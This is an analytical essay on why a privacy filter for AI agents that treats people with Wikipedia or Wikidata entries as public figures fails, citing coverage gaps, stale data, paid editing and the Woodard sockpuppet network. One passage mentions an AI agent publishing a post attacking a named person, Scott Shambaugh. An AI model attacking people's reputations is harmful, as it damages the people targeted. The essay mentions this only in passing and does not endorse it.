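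Wikidata covers more officials than English Wikipedia does, but the quality of its data depends heavily on the country. mySociety's *Improving the quality and consistency of political data in Wikidata* (2018) reported consistent, up-to-date data on current national legislatures for at least 39 countries, with work under way on more than 60. OpenSanctions' *Wikidata contains many gaps in its political data* (2026) reports that entries for politicians in smaller or less digitally documented countries are still often incomplete.

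These gaps are a particular problem for a filter that requires a public office, which is otherwise the most defensible threshold. Wikidata records an office for 97.9% of the speakers of the German parliament. For Kenya, EveryPolitician's *Editing Wikidata* notes that a search for "member of parliament Kenya" returned more than 450 results, but Wikidata had no item for the position. Editors record an office by linking a person's item to the position's item, so they couldn't properly record the office for Kenyan members until somebody created that item. A filter could find a Kenyan member's item and still classify her as holding no office.

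Coverage gaps also exist within rich countries. *Speaker Mining*, the project on broadcast guests, found that over a third of the guests had no link to Wikidata, although its sample included major German talk shows. Volunteers can work through a parliament's membership list, but they have no such list of campaigners and local experts.

### Language editions and missing labels

A filter can miss a public figure who has a good Wikipedia article if the article is in a language edition the filter doesn't search. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of how editions describe the same history, cites earlier research showing that editions give disproportionate attention to the places where their language is spoken. It also reports that Romanian and Hungarian editors used 119 sources for one medieval battle, only two of which were common to both. English Wikipedia accepts sources in any language,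 but a volunteer who can't read the Bengali press is unlikely to write about the officials it covers.

English is still probably the best choice for a filter that searches only one edition. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) describes a 2018 comparison of 40 editions, in which English covered on average 34% of the material on the people, places and traditions associated with other languages. The comparison is old and includes much besides people, so 34% is not a coverage rate for public figures, but it suggests that an English-only filter would miss many people who have articles in other editions.

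Malabika Banerjee, an invented example, heads a district council in West Bengal, India. Bengali newspapers often report on her decisions, and she has an article in Bengali Wikipedia but in no other edition. Her surname has two common English forms, the everyday "Banerjee" and the more formal "Bandyopadhyay", which is closer to the Bengali spelling. An agent writes in English that Malabika Banerjee approved new flood defences. Whether the filter treats her as a public figure depends on how it looks her up and on what editors have added to her Wikidata item.

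| What the filter checks | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Titles in English Wikipedia | False block | Her only article is in Bengali |
| English labels in Wikidata | False block | Her item has only a Bengali label |
| English labels, after an editor adds "Malabika Bandyopadhyay" | False block | The agent used the other form of her surname |
| English labels and aliases, after an editor also adds "Malabika Banerjee" | Correct release | The alias matches |
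| The same, with at least two sitelinks required | False block | Her item has one sitelink |
| The same, with a public office required instead | Correct release only if the item records her office | Editors may not have added it |

If the agent had written the same sentence in Bengali, a search of Bengali labels would have found her. The filter would have released her name in one language and blocked it in another, even though the statement and her public role were the same.

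The opposite problem arises when an agent writes in a language with few labels. In Kronk's data, 68.2% of people have a label in German, 62.5% in French and 41.5% in Mandarin Chinese, but only 18.2% have one in Hindi and 5.1% in Swahili. A filter that searched only Hindi labels would miss more than four in five of the people in the audit, however famous they were elsewhere.

The practical damage is probably smaller than these percentages suggest. Many of the people without Hindi labels, such as minor Norwegian footballers, are unlikely ever to be mentioned in Hindi text. A filter for Swahili text can often search English labels instead, because both languages use the Latin alphabet. Hindi uses a different script, so the filter would first have to convert the name, which may have several possible English spellings. Counts of Indian politicians with Hindi labels and Tanzanian politicians with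 Swahili labels would be more useful, but Kronk's totals don't separate these groups.

Aliases help with variant spellings only if someone has added them. English-language newspapers spelled the surname of Libya's former ruler as Gaddafi, Qaddafi and Kadafi, among other forms. He was famous enough for editors to record many of these spellings, but they are unlikely to do the same for a Libyan mayor. Kronk found English aliases for 42.3% of people, German ones for 18.4% and Mandarin ones for 8.2%.

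Thresholds based on fame add to the disadvantage. *Demographic disparity in Wikipedia coverage* (2025) tracked more than a million biographies in the 12 largest editions between 2010 and 2020. Its measures of coverage included article length and the number of languages a person appeared in. Some underrepresented nationalities still had less coverage at the end. Everyone in the study already had an article, so this gap is in addition to any gap in who gets one. If people of those nationalities appear in fewer languages, a sitelink threshold would exclude more of them.

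Ready-made lists of notable people can have the same effect. The study of historical incomes kept only people with articles in at least two languages, to exclude local biographies that existed only in a major language such as English or French. This rule is a reasonable way to reduce language bias in historical research, but a filter that used it would exclude Banerjee.

The list it started from, *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD*, ranks people by the number of Wikipedia editions that cover them, the total length of their articles, page views, external links, and how many basic details editors have recorded. Someone with a single short article would score poorly on most of these even if everyone in her district knew her. A missing birth date would lower her score further, though it doesn't affect whether she is a public figure.

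A designer could avoid some of these failures by searching labels and aliases in every language, trying common transliterations, and accepting a single article in a language spoken where the person holds office. This would release Banerjee's name, but a broader search also creates more collisions between people with similar names. Small Wikipedia editions often have few editors to check new articles, so a lone article in one of them may be weaker evidence of independent coverage.

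Searching more editions would probably help less in much of Africa. According to *African science and tech missing from Wikipedia*, there are 18 editions in African languages, with Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Somali and Zulu among the largest. Africans speak well over a thousand languages, so most of these languages have no edition to search. OpenSanctions has built a tool that uses language models to extract politicians' details from Wikipedia articles and asks volunteers to check them before adding them to Wikidata. The tool could add a missing office to the Wikidata item of a Kenyan legislator who has an article, but it can't extract anything about a Nigerian state commissioner whom no edition covers.

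## Late, outdated and permanent entries

An official can have an entry that the filter finds without trouble and still get the wrong decision, because people enter and leave public life on dates that an encyclopedia records late or not at all. The currency premise of the entry test is that whatever made someone public still holds on the day the agent publishes. Four delays can break it:

1. from becoming a public figure to getting an entry
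2. from a change in the person's life to a change in the entry
3. from a change in the entry to the copy that the filter reads
4. from leaving public life to losing public status

Volunteers can write and update entries faster, and operators can install newer copies. The delay after someone stops being a public figure is harder to shorten, because neither Wikipedia nor Wikidata has a way to record that change.

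### Waiting for an entry

Wikipedia is slow to add people by design. Its notability guideline calls the encyclopedia "a lagging indicator of notability". A subject qualifies only after the outside world has taken notice, and a brief burst of news may not be enough.

*The Birth of Collective Memories* (2017) measured how long 79,482 subjects in an 18-month stream of news and social media went from first mention to the creation of their Wikipedia articles. The median was 221 days for all subjects, 254 for people and 284 for office-holders. The researchers suggest that politicians are slow to get articles because their careers build gradually and start in local media. Jeffrey Chiesa, who became New Jersey's attorney general in 2012, was mentioned 31,560 times before he had an article.

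These figures may overstate the delay between taking office and getting an article, because they count from the first mention, which may come months before an election or appointment. They may also understate it, because an 18-month stream can't contain a two-year wait and the data leave out everyone who never got an article. For local officials the omission probably matters more, since most never get one.

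An older study, *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (Fetahu, Anand and Anand, 2015), found longer waits. It matched New York Times articles from 2001 to 2007 with the edit history of English Wikipedia. For 57.1% of the subjects, the Wikipedia article came more than a year after the newspaper's first mention. The paper describes people as especially slow to get articles but gives a figure of almost 37% for them, so the two percentages must have different bases. The study is good evidence that waits of over a year used to be common, but Wikipedia was new at the time and its editors were still catching up with subjects that had been famous for decades, so it doesn't show that such waits are still common.

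Sudden news can greatly shorten the wait. In *Black Lives Matter in Wikipedia*, Twyman, Keegan and Shaw (2016) examined articles about the deaths of African Americans that the movement protested. They found that editors covered new topics faster as the movement gained prominence, although many of these articles are about a death rather than the person's life. Fetahu and colleagues cite the cartoonist Corinne Rey, known as Coco, whose article appeared five days after the one on the Charlie Hebdo shootings of January 2015.

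The wait therefore seems shortest for people caught up in a sudden event, whose public status is often doubtful, and longer for officials whose decisions an agent has good reason to report. It would help to know how many new members of a parliament have articles the morning after an election. *Wikipedia and Westminster* (2020) used articles on all 650 British MPs elected in 2017, but with text collected in 2019, after editors had had two years to write any missing ones.

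### Updating an entry

Editors react fastest to deaths, but they don't race to record changes such as a resignation from a regional health board. Ripoll and colleagues cite research showing that editors begin updating the average subject's article on the day of death. When Elizabeth II died in 2022, editors congratulated a user called Sydwhunte on being the first to add the news to the site, according to Michigan Public's *Fastest 'was' in the West* (2022).

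Wikidata tends to be updated later than Wikipedia. *Open Domain Knowledge Extraction for Knowledge Graphs* (2023) found that facts reached Wikidata on average 69 days after Wikipedia in a random sample of queries, and 85 days after in cases that came from social media complaints. *ODKE+* (2025) also gives 69 days, apparently from the same measurement. The facts that most often went stale included height, net worth and children, and the list of top examples doesn't include public office, so applying the 69-day average to a resignation is a guess.

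Nobody seems to have published a count of how many Wikidata statements about office are out of date. The nearest evidence comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which checked questions built from obscure Wikidata facts and found that about 75% of those on company headquarters had stale answers. Wikidata still placed Roku's headquarters in Los Gatos, for instance, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. An official's post, like a headquarters, may change once, years after anyone last looked at the item. The stale share must be far lower than 75% for national legislators, whose items volunteers check against membership lists, but it might be close to that for former town councillors.

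The likely error is a missing end date. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) identified current legislators by finding people whose Wikidata items recorded a seat and discarding those with an end date. For the U.S. Senate, Wikidata offered no other way to identify current members. A missing end date can mean that the senator is still in office or that nobody has recorded the departure, and a filter can't distinguish the two. Ignoring end dates would be worse, because the filter would then include everyone with a recorded office. Nearly all of the 4,325 people in *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* have one, but at least 51% of the 4,325 are dead.

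Language editions can also be out of date at different times. *InfoSync* (2023) proposes rules for repairing the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles, including one that copies newer information from languages with plenty of online text to those with less. This makes sense for a film star, but if a district official in West Bengal resigns, Bengali editors will probably hear of it first, and the English box will need to be updated from the Bengali one.

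### Old copies

Wikimedia, which hosts both sites, regularly publishes complete copies of them, called dumps. An operator can download one and look names up without contacting the sites again. The data then get older until the operator replaces the dump with a newer one.

Researchers often freeze their data so that others can repeat an experiment. *AKEW* (2024) took its examples of real-world changes from a Wikidata dump of September 2023, and *StaleBench* (2026) uses facts from 2010 to 2020. A designer who borrowed a list of office-holders from such a benchmark would also inherit its cut-off date.

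A language model's memory is also dated, and its contents don't all come from the same time. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) used 8,746 Wikidata records of one office-holder succeeding another to study conflicts between outdated and current knowledge in models. The posts included heads of state, heads of government, chief executives and head coaches. A filter that relies on a model's memory to check whether someone is still a minister may get an outdated answer.

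### Leaving public life

Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, notability is not temporary, so a person who has had significant coverage doesn't need to keep receiving it. *Notability does not degrade over time*, an essay by Wikipedia editors that isn't official policy, compares notability to a ratchet because it can rise or stay level but never fall. This suits an encyclopedia, whose readers may want to look up a minister from 1990. Editors can still reassess old articles, but they ask whether the sources were ever good enough, not whether the subject has returned to private life.

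An American court came close to the same position in the case of William James Sidis. In 1910 he was a famous child prodigy who lectured to mathematicians at eleven. As an adult he avoided attention and worked as a clerk. In August 1937, The New Yorker traced him for its series "Where Are They Now?" and described his untidy room in Boston, his laugh and his collection of streetcar transfers. Sidis sued for invasion of privacy. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against him in *Sidis v. F-R Pub. Corporation* (1940), although it called the article "merciless" and accepted that he had tried hard to stay out of sight.

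The court reasoned that Sidis "was once a public figure" and that his later life was "still a matter of public concern" because it showed whether he had fulfilled his early promise. In its view, it would have made no difference if he had hated the attention as a boy. In December 1940 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

The ruling in *Sidis* is narrower than its occasional summary, "once a public figure, always a public figure". The court left open whether a publisher could be liable for newsworthy revelations if they were intimate and unwarranted enough. It also relied on a particular link between Sidis's fame as a boy and his life as a man. The later life of a former district councillor is unlikely to attract the same curiosity.

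Under European law, by contrast, processing accurate information can be lawful at first and become unlawful later. In *Google Spain SL and Google Inc v Gonzales* (2014), a Spaniard, Mario Costeja González, objected that a Google search for his name led to 16-year-old newspaper announcements of a property auction to recover social security debts. The European Court of Justice held that processing can become unlawful once the information is "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant" to its original purpose. The person can then have the links removed from the results for their name without proving that they cause harm, unless the person's role in public life gives the public a stronger interest in finding the information.

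Costeja González was a private individual, according to an Irish parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2014). His case therefore shows that public interest in a fact, here his debts, can expire, not that a public figure can become private again. But the Court's test considers the person's position at the time of the request, so an old public role may count for less. English Wikipedia's article on the judgment has his name in its title, so a loose title search for him would now find a match.

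The two rulings conflict mainly over the passage of time. The New Yorker's story was about the 27 years since Sidis's fame, and the American court accepted the public's curiosity about them. In *Google Spain*, the Court counted the 16 years since the announcements in favour of the person who wanted to be left alone. But the ruling left the announcements in the newspaper's archive, and the Court noted that publishers may have a journalistic exemption that search engines lack, so someone in Sidis's position might still lose a case against a magazine in Europe.

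An agent could resemble either defendant. It writes articles, as a magazine does, but it can also gather scattered records under one name into a profile, which is what worried the European Court about search engines. The European reasoning fits better when an agent finds an old debt this way. A test that only checks whether someone has an entry can't apply that reasoning, because it gives the same result whether the person left public life last week or 27 years ago.

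### One official from 2021 to 2031

Ruth Ellingham is an invented official. On 1 March 2021, a minister appoints her chief inspector of a national rail safety agency, and the press mentions her for the first time. Her English Wikipedia article appears 284 days later, on 10 December 2021, along with a Wikidata item that records her office. She resigns on 15 September 2023 and becomes a piano teacher. Editors update her article the day she resigns but don't add an end date in Wikidata until 23 November, 69 days later. One filter installs a new copy of both sites every 1 July, and another checks the live sites.

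The filter should release her name when the agent writes about her inspections while she is in office, and block it when the agent writes about her divorce after she resigns. The table compares a filter that requires an English Wikipedia article with one that requires Wikidata to list a current public office.

| Date | Situation | Article required, yearly copy | Article required, live lookup | Current office required, yearly copy | Current office required, live lookup |
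|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2021 | In office, no entry | False block | False block | False block | False block |
| 11 December 2021 | In office, entry one day old | False block | Correct release | False block | Correct release |
| 2 July 2022 | In office, new copy installed | Correct release | Correct release | Correct release | Correct release |
| 16 September 2023 | Resigned, no end date yet | False release | False release | False release | False release |
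| 24 November 2023 | End date in Wikidata | False release | False release | False release | Correct block |
| 2 July 2024 | End date in the new copy | False release | False release | Correct block | Correct block |
| 2 March 2031 | Private for over seven years | False release | False release | Correct block | Correct block |

If the filter requires an article, live lookup reduces the period of false blocks from 487 days to 284. After the resignation, live lookup makes no difference, because the filter keeps releasing texts about her divorce for as long as the article exists, whether it uses live lookup or the yearly copy. Requiring a current office stops the false releases after 69 days with live lookup and after 290 days with the yearly copy.

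That rule can cause an error that the table doesn't show. Suppose a bridge that Ellingham passed as safe in 2022 collapses in 2031. She is still a public figure with regard to that inspection, but the filter would block her name because she no longer holds the office. A better filter would use the start and end dates to check whether the text concerns what she did in office. It would need to keep the dates of past offices and read the whole text, which is much harder than looking up a name. *StaleBench* similarly warns against overwriting old facts where the history is itself the record.

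### Live lookup or a fixed copy

Live lookup is more current than a stored copy, but edits can change its answer. When news of Michael Jackson's death broke in 2009, before officials had confirmed it, editors changed the tense of his article and his date of death back and forth. *MJ no more* (2013) recounts that the resulting load took Wikipedia down. The edits would not have affected a filter that checked only whether he had an article, but the outage would have. The filter would have had to block every name it looked up or fall back on a stored copy.

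Article titles can change too. In the days after Elizabeth II died, according to Michigan Public, her son's article went from "Charles, Prince of Wales" to "Charles III" and then to "Charles, King of the United Kingdom". A live lookup by title would have needed redirects to keep finding him. A live filter also acts on bad edits for as long as they remain in an article. Even on the 650 MPs' articles, people without an account made about 55,000 of the 231,000 edits, though most of these were presumably harmless.

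A fixed copy gives the same answer to the same lookup until the operator replaces it. The operator can test the copy before use and, if someone complains, reconstruct why the filter released a name. A live filter can provide much of this benefit by recording which version of the article it used, since Wikipedia keeps old versions. It should also save the entry itself, because the public can't see the history of a deleted article.

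A lookup that appears live may use an old copy of the page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI search services with questions about live web pages and counted an answer as stale only if a control answer matched the page and the service's answer didn't. Anthropic's service gave 20 stale answers, compared with 3 cases in which the control was wrong, which is strong evidence that it sometimes relied on old copies. The counts were 12 against 4 for xAI, 17 against 13 for Google and 10 against 9 for OpenAI, too close to establish whether those services did the same. A designer who wants current entries should have the filter query Wikipedia or Wikidata directly.

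Fetahu and colleagues argue that a service that updates its list of subjects less than once a month would miss about half of the subjects it could catch with daily updates. This is hard to reconcile with their own table, in which only about 1% of articles appeared within a month before or after the first news report. In Ellingham's case, monthly updates would add at most 31 days to a wait of 284 days.

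A sensible compromise is to use a monthly copy and add a live check before each release. The filter would release a name only if the entry was in the copy and still met the threshold when the agent published, so a deletion or a new end date would take effect at once. Like a minimum age for articles, the rule would also keep out new pages, although it would block new officials for up to a month longer. But if the threshold is having an article, the filter will still release a text about Ellingham's divorce in 2031, because her article will be accurate, up to date and in every copy.

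## Entries written by their own subjects

An accurate, up-to-date entry about the right person can still exist only because that person wanted one. This breaks the admission premise, the assumption that people have entries because independent sources covered them. A self-written entry may show only that its subject had the time or money to create it. Wikipedia discourages such entries but doesn't ban them, and it relies on volunteers to notice the ones that break its rules.

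### The rules on writing about yourself

Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline applies to anyone who writes about themselves, their family, friends, clients or employer. The April 2024 version strongly discourages these people from directly editing articles on those subjects. They should disclose the connection and propose changes on the article's talk page, where other editors can check them. To create a new article about themselves, they should submit a draft for review. The main exception is that people may correct defamation or a serious error about themselves right away.

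The rules on payment are stricter. Wikipedia's paid-contribution disclosure policy requires paid editors to name their employer, their client and any other relevant affiliation. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia and Wikidata, sets this requirement in its terms of use. A paid editor who follows the rules can still get an article accepted if the sources are good enough.

Wanting an article counts neither for nor against its subject. *The more reason you have to want an article on yourself*, an essay by Wikipedia editors, says that what matters is whether a significant number of complete strangers care enough to write and read about you. A self-written article harms a filter only if its subject doesn't meet that standard, because an independent editor could have written an article on anyone who does from the same sources.

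An entry test can't easily tell these articles apart, because paid editors disclose their connection on user pages, on talk pages or in edit summaries, and a filter that looks up only titles and sitelinks doesn't check those places. In 2012, a Munich court ruled that companies engage in covert advertising when they edit Wikipedia to influence customers. It said readers can't be expected to search user and talk pages for disclosures.

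Wikidata's rules on payment are much the same. The Foundation lets each project replace its disclosure rule. Wikimedia Commons's paid-contribution disclosure policy, *Divulgació de les contribucions pagades*, lists only four projects that had chosen a laxer rule by February 2019, and Wikidata isn't among them. The bigger difference is Wikidata's lower bar for inclusion. Wiki Education's training page *What belongs in Wikidata?* advises that data which can link to other items is probably a good fit. An entry for almost anyone could link to a school, an employer or a home town.

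*How to Fix Your Wikidata to Improve Your Google Knowledge Panel*, a guide from the marketing firm BlitzMetrics, describes edits to real people's items, including that of the firm's own Dennis Yu, to improve the box of facts that Google shows beside search results. Yu's companion guide, *The Wikidata SOP*, describes an athlete's item that had no sitelinks and took nearly all its claims from one sports website. A filter that treats anyone with a Wikidata item as a public figure would have included the athlete.

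Volunteers do delete some promotional items. A collection of Wikidata deletion debates on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, includes a January 2024 request in which an editor gave the reason as "Self-promotion of another rapper". The word "another" suggests that the editor had seen rappers do this before.

### David Woodard in 335 languages

A sitelink threshold should screen out most self-promotion, since few people can persuade 15 separate communities of editors to write about them. But one person or a small group can write the articles themselves, as David Woodard's case shows.

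Woodard is an American artist and musician. He became known in the 1990s for building replicas of the Dreamachine, a flickering light device, and later wrote music for the execution of the Oklahoma City bomber, Timothy McVeigh. By 2025 he had articles in 335 language editions, more than any other subject, including the United States. *The article in the most languages*, an investigation by the Wikipedia editor Grnrchst published in The Signpost that August, found that established editors had created only six of these articles. They were the German article of 2010, the English one of 2014, and later ones in Persian, Arabic, Punjabi and Egyptian Arabic.

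An account called Swmmng created at least 92 articles about Woodard between August 2017 and 6 March 2019, or about one every six days. The great majority were very short, and Grnrchst thinks Swmmng probably used machine translation. Users who weren't logged in had also been adding articles since December 2018, but they almost stopped on 11 March, the day another editor asked Swmmng about the articles. From December 2021 to June 2025, 183 different accounts created one article each. Each account made dozens of minor edits to unrelated pages, published its article about Woodard, made a dozen or so more edits and then stopped editing. Users who weren't logged in created most of the other articles, often through proxy servers that hid their location.

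Grnrchst concluded that Woodard, or someone close to him, ran the network to promote him. The evidence included the accounts' shared interests, their identical style of edit summaries, and close-up photographs of Woodard that they had uploaded as their own work. A later investigation by Wikipedia's editors confirmed that the main accounts were connected, but the claim that Woodard or someone close to him ran them is still an inference.

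After Grnrchst posted a preliminary report, the stewards, volunteers who look after small editions, deleted at least 235 of the articles. In the remaining editions, some of their own editors then deleted the article and others improved it. A month after the full report of 30 June 2025, about 20 articles were left.

The table applies two thresholds that researchers have used for lists of famous people.

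| Articles counted | Number | At least 15 languages | More than 25 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles before the clean-up | 335 | Passes | Passes |
| Articles that established editors created | 6 | Fails | Fails |
| Articles left after the clean-up | About 20 | Passes | Fails |

Even if all six articles by established editors survived, about 14 of the 20 were not started by established editors. Woodard therefore still passes the 15-language rule because of the campaign, even after one of the most thorough clean-ups Wikipedia's editors have carried out. Dismissing the 14 completely would be unfair, since some editions looked at the evidence and chose to keep their article. But some discussions were still going on, so the 20 include articles that nobody had yet decided to keep.

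By mid-August 2017, Woodard had articles in at least five editions: German, English, Simple English, Czech and Spanish. At one article every six days, Swmmng would have needed about two months to reach a threshold of 15 editions and about four months to pass one of 25. The other seven or so years of work made no difference to a filter with either threshold.

The threshold fails because it counts each sitelink as a separate community's judgment. Many small editions have too few active editors to examine a new article, and those editors may welcome any help. A user of the Tumbuka edition told Grnrchst that they had felt "hope and joy" that a small community had gained a native speaker, but that was before they learned the account was part of the network.

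Counting only large editions wouldn't solve the problem, because Swmmng covered most of those first. It would also exclude people such as Malabika Banerjee, the district official whose only article is in Bengali. A filter could instead count the accounts that created the articles. That would have counted Swmmng's 92 articles as one, but the 183 single-use accounts would have looked like 183 independent authors. Counting only accounts with a long record of editing other subjects would work better, although it would also exclude genuine beginners.

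The network also added Woodard's name to at least 93 other English Wikipedia articles, including those on pliers and the brown pelican. If these mentions are links, they can mislead entity linkers that count links, making them more likely to match another David Woodard's name to the artist.

Newspapers wrote about Woodard's performances long before Swmmng appeared, so an agent could reasonably name him when discussing them. But the 335 sitelinks are no better evidence that he is a public figure than the six articles by established editors. The same method would produce sitelinks for someone no newspaper had ever mentioned, as long as other editors didn't check the sources.

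### Finding the hidden author

The Woodard network operated for about a decade, and Grnrchst believes it succeeded until there were too many articles to ignore. Someone who only wanted to pass a filter could stop at 16 languages, which would attract much less attention.

Software can find some of these authors earlier. *Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia* (Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier trained on features of articles and of the accounts that created them. Its AUROC was 0.98, meaning it would rate a random undisclosed paid article as more suspicious than a random ordinary one 98% of the time. According to a review in The Signpost, one of the most useful features was the share of an account's edits that changed fewer than ten bytes. Paid editors typically make about ten tiny edits to earn the right to publish an article, then publish the promotional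 one. Joshi's 2020 thesis of the same title reports that an extended version could outperform earlier methods after as few as two edits, and that Wikipedia was considering whether to use the system.

Those scores don't directly show how well a filter would work, because the share of false alarms depends on how rare paid articles are. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of 10,000 biographies are undisclosed paid work, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the others. It would flag 180 paid articles and 490 ordinary ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. A filter that blocked every flagged person would likewise block many people by mistake whenever ordinary articles greatly outnumber paid ones.

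Editors who hide their connections can also adapt to Wikipedia's deletion rules. A commenter on Wikimedia Phabricator, where volunteers and staff discuss software, writes that most promotional authors have learned to avoid speedy deletion by including a claim of significance. Many also avoid the special deletion process for unsourced biographies by citing unreliable sources. Those citations might get an article past a filter that counts references without checking their reliability.

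Another approach is to compare the writing of several accounts to see whether one person runs them. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) finds this harder when the accounts leave few or no messages, and warns that future groups might use language models to disguise their style or make the edits for them. Grnrchst, who had to compare accounts across hundreds of editions by their behaviour, would already have been familiar with both problems.

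A filter that uses a language model could investigate entries the same way, but it would have to look well beyond the article. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tests web agents on Wikipedia cases in which the article reads well and cites a real source, but the decisive evidence is in the edit history or in other articles. In one case, three accounts edit the same article in a short period, and no single view of the page reveals the pattern. In another, an automatic alarm has flagged an accurate, properly sourced edit, which the agent should leave alone. A filter needs to detect hidden manipulation and also recognize false alarms, because treating every promotional-looking biography as fake would block real public figures with overeager publicists.

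Editors' existing warnings are easier to use. Wikipedia has a tag for suspected autobiographies. The tag also places the article in a monthly category that a program can read, according to a copy of its instructions on CAPipedia, the Civil Air Patrol's wiki. The filter could treat a tagged article as undecided, like one under discussion for deletion. This would miss every autobiography that nobody had recognised, presumably including the most skilful ones.

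### Paid biographies and their customers

Nobody has a reliable count of undisclosed paid or self-written biographies, because the people who write them try to make them look like ordinary articles. The figures available for known cases are mostly counts of accounts. Editors blocked more than 250 accounts connected with the firm Wiki-PR in 2013, and 381 in another network in 2015. The Signpost's *2019 Picture of the Year, 200 French paid editing accounts blocked* (2020) reports that French editors posed as customers to identify paid-editing firms and shut down more than 200 accounts, 80 of which they believed belonged to several public relations firms. Many paid articles are about companies, so these figures can't show what share of biographies are paid or self-written.

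More ordinary cases appear in the daily lists of articles that editors want to delete. In June 2025, Wikipedia (2025) listed an article about a musician, created by an editor already blocked for undisclosed paid editing. It also listed a biography by an account that had been trying to create an article about that person since 2021. Editors called the sources for both articles too weak.

Bans don't reliably stop paid editing. Editors banned the company Status Labs in 2013, but The Signpost's *The ball is in your court* (2020) reports that seven years later they voted 100 to 2 to ask the Wikimedia Foundation to enforce its terms of use against the firm.

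Some of the people who pay for edits to their own articles are rich. The Signpost found that the webmaster of Greg Lindberg's personal site had edited the Wikipedia article on Lindberg, a businessman with several mansions. The webmaster said on Wikipedia that a security company paid him, and Lindberg owned that company. The Signpost also reports that a blocked account created the article on the banker Andrea Orcel in 2018, that a second blocked account expanded it, and that both were probably paid. In 2020 another account claimed to be restructuring the article at Orcel's request.

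Orcel had been offered the job of running Santander, one of Europe's largest banks, so he would be a public figure in matters of banking no matter who wrote his article. In his case, paid editing makes the entry poor evidence, but the filter's result is still right. Paid editing does more damage when nobody would otherwise have written about the subject. Such people can write an entry or pay for one, and an agent using the filter could then name them, but it could not name a well-known regional minister who has no article.

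### Encyclopedias that a machine writes

A filter can also find entries that no volunteer has written or checked. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI opened Grokipedia, an encyclopedia produced by its language model Grok. At launch, readers could report errors but not edit the articles, and some articles were close copies of Wikipedia's.

Other editors can at least nominate a Wikipedia article for deletion. In a machine-written encyclopedia, the publisher decides which subjects qualify and can add a biography with almost no effort. Whether that biography reflects independent coverage depends on the model's sources. If a personal website and a few press releases are enough, the subject can supply them all. An attacker can also supply source material. A model that found an AI agent's post attacking Scott Shambaugh could use it in a biography of him, and a filter that accepted the biography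 as evidence that he is a public figure would let the next attack through.

A machine-written encyclopedia may keep its copy of a Wikipedia biography after volunteers delete the original. A filter that accepts an entry in either source would then still treat the subject as a public figure. Requiring an entry in both adds little protection, because one may be copied from the other. Until there is good evidence on whom such an encyclopedia includes and why, a designer should not count its entries.

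### Entries that their subjects don't want

Other people want their entry removed. Some were once well known and want their privacy back, while others never wanted the attention. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline warns people who seek an article about themselves that others may add facts they would have preferred to keep obscure, and that editors may refuse a later request to delete it.

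Courts can force the removal of particular facts from an article. In 2025, The Signpost reported that the Wikimedia Foundation had complied with a court order to remove four categories of content from one man's article and to hand over limited data on the eight editors who had added it. The Foundation also appealed to the European Court of Human Rights. The rest of the article stayed online, so a filter that checks only whether an article exists would still class the man as public and could release the facts the court had ordered removed.

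A person's opponents can also write their entry. Wikipedia's "What Wikipedia is not" policy forbids articles written purely to attack someone's reputation, and its conflict of interest guideline covers opponents as well as friends. These rules work only if someone notices the violation. In 2005, an anonymous user posted a hoax biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler with false allegations about him.

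An operator could let people request that the filter stop treating their entry as evidence that they are public. A retired piano teacher with an old article would then regain some of the privacy lost under the entry test. A serving minister could use the same request to block criticism, so the operator would have to refuse it in matters of public office.

### Whether seeking publicity makes someone public

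Self-written entries can do harm even though their subjects chose to be known, because that choice alone does not make someone a public figure. The U.S. Supreme Court gave some weight to such a choice in *Gertz*, but it was thinking of people who enter a particular public controversy, which is different from publishing a flattering account of one's career. In *Firestone*, the Court held that a woman who had given a few press conferences during her divorce was not a public figure.

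European judges have given more weight to publicity-seeking. The actor in *Axel Springer* had talked about his private life in interviews, and the European Court of Human Rights held that this reduced the protection he could expect. It added that past cooperation with the press does not remove all protection. How much protection a person loses depends on what they have chosen to reveal.

The same approach suits self-written entries. Someone who creates an article calling himself an award-winning composer has invited questions about the award, but not about his health. If he never won it, an agent should be able to say so and name him.

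A filter would also need evidence that the person sought the publicity. Most entries don't reveal who wrote them, and editors are not allowed to expose one another's identities even when they suspect a conflict of interest. An admirer, a relative or an enemy could have created the page. In Woodard's case, editors compared accounts for months, and the investigator could still conclude only that it was Woodard or someone close to him, who may have acted without his agreement.

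## How coverage gaps become filter errors

Missing, outdated and self-written entries lead to false blocks or false releases. These mistakes are more common for some groups than others, so an average error rate over all the names an agent uses can hide that the filter works well for one group and badly for another.

### Two error rates

A group's false-block rate is the share of its public figures whose names the filter blocks. If the filter finds every entry that exists, this rate is one minus the group's coverage rate. The false-release rate is the share of the group's private individuals whose names the filter releases, because they have an entry or because the filter matches them to someone else's.

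In the following invented example, an agent names 1,000 people from two groups. None of the private individuals has an entry, so every false release comes from a wrong match.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures named | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Coverage rate | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Correct releases | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| False blocks | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Private individuals named | 400 | 300 | 700 |
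| False-release rate | 2% | 6% | 3.7% |
| False releases | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Private share of released names | 6% | 38% | 15% |

The filter blocks 70% of group B's public figures, compared with 40% of group A's, and is three times as likely to release the name of a private individual from group B as one from group A.

The overall false-release rate is 3.7%, but 26 of the 176 released names (15%) belong to private individuals. The share is higher because the agent names more than twice as many private individuals as public figures, and the filter blocks half of the public figures. An agent that writes a neighbourhood newsletter might name 50 public figures and 950 private individuals. At the same overall rates, the filter would release 25 public figures' names and about 35 private individuals' names. A designer who tested the filter only on national news would not expect private individuals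 to outnumber public figures among the released names.

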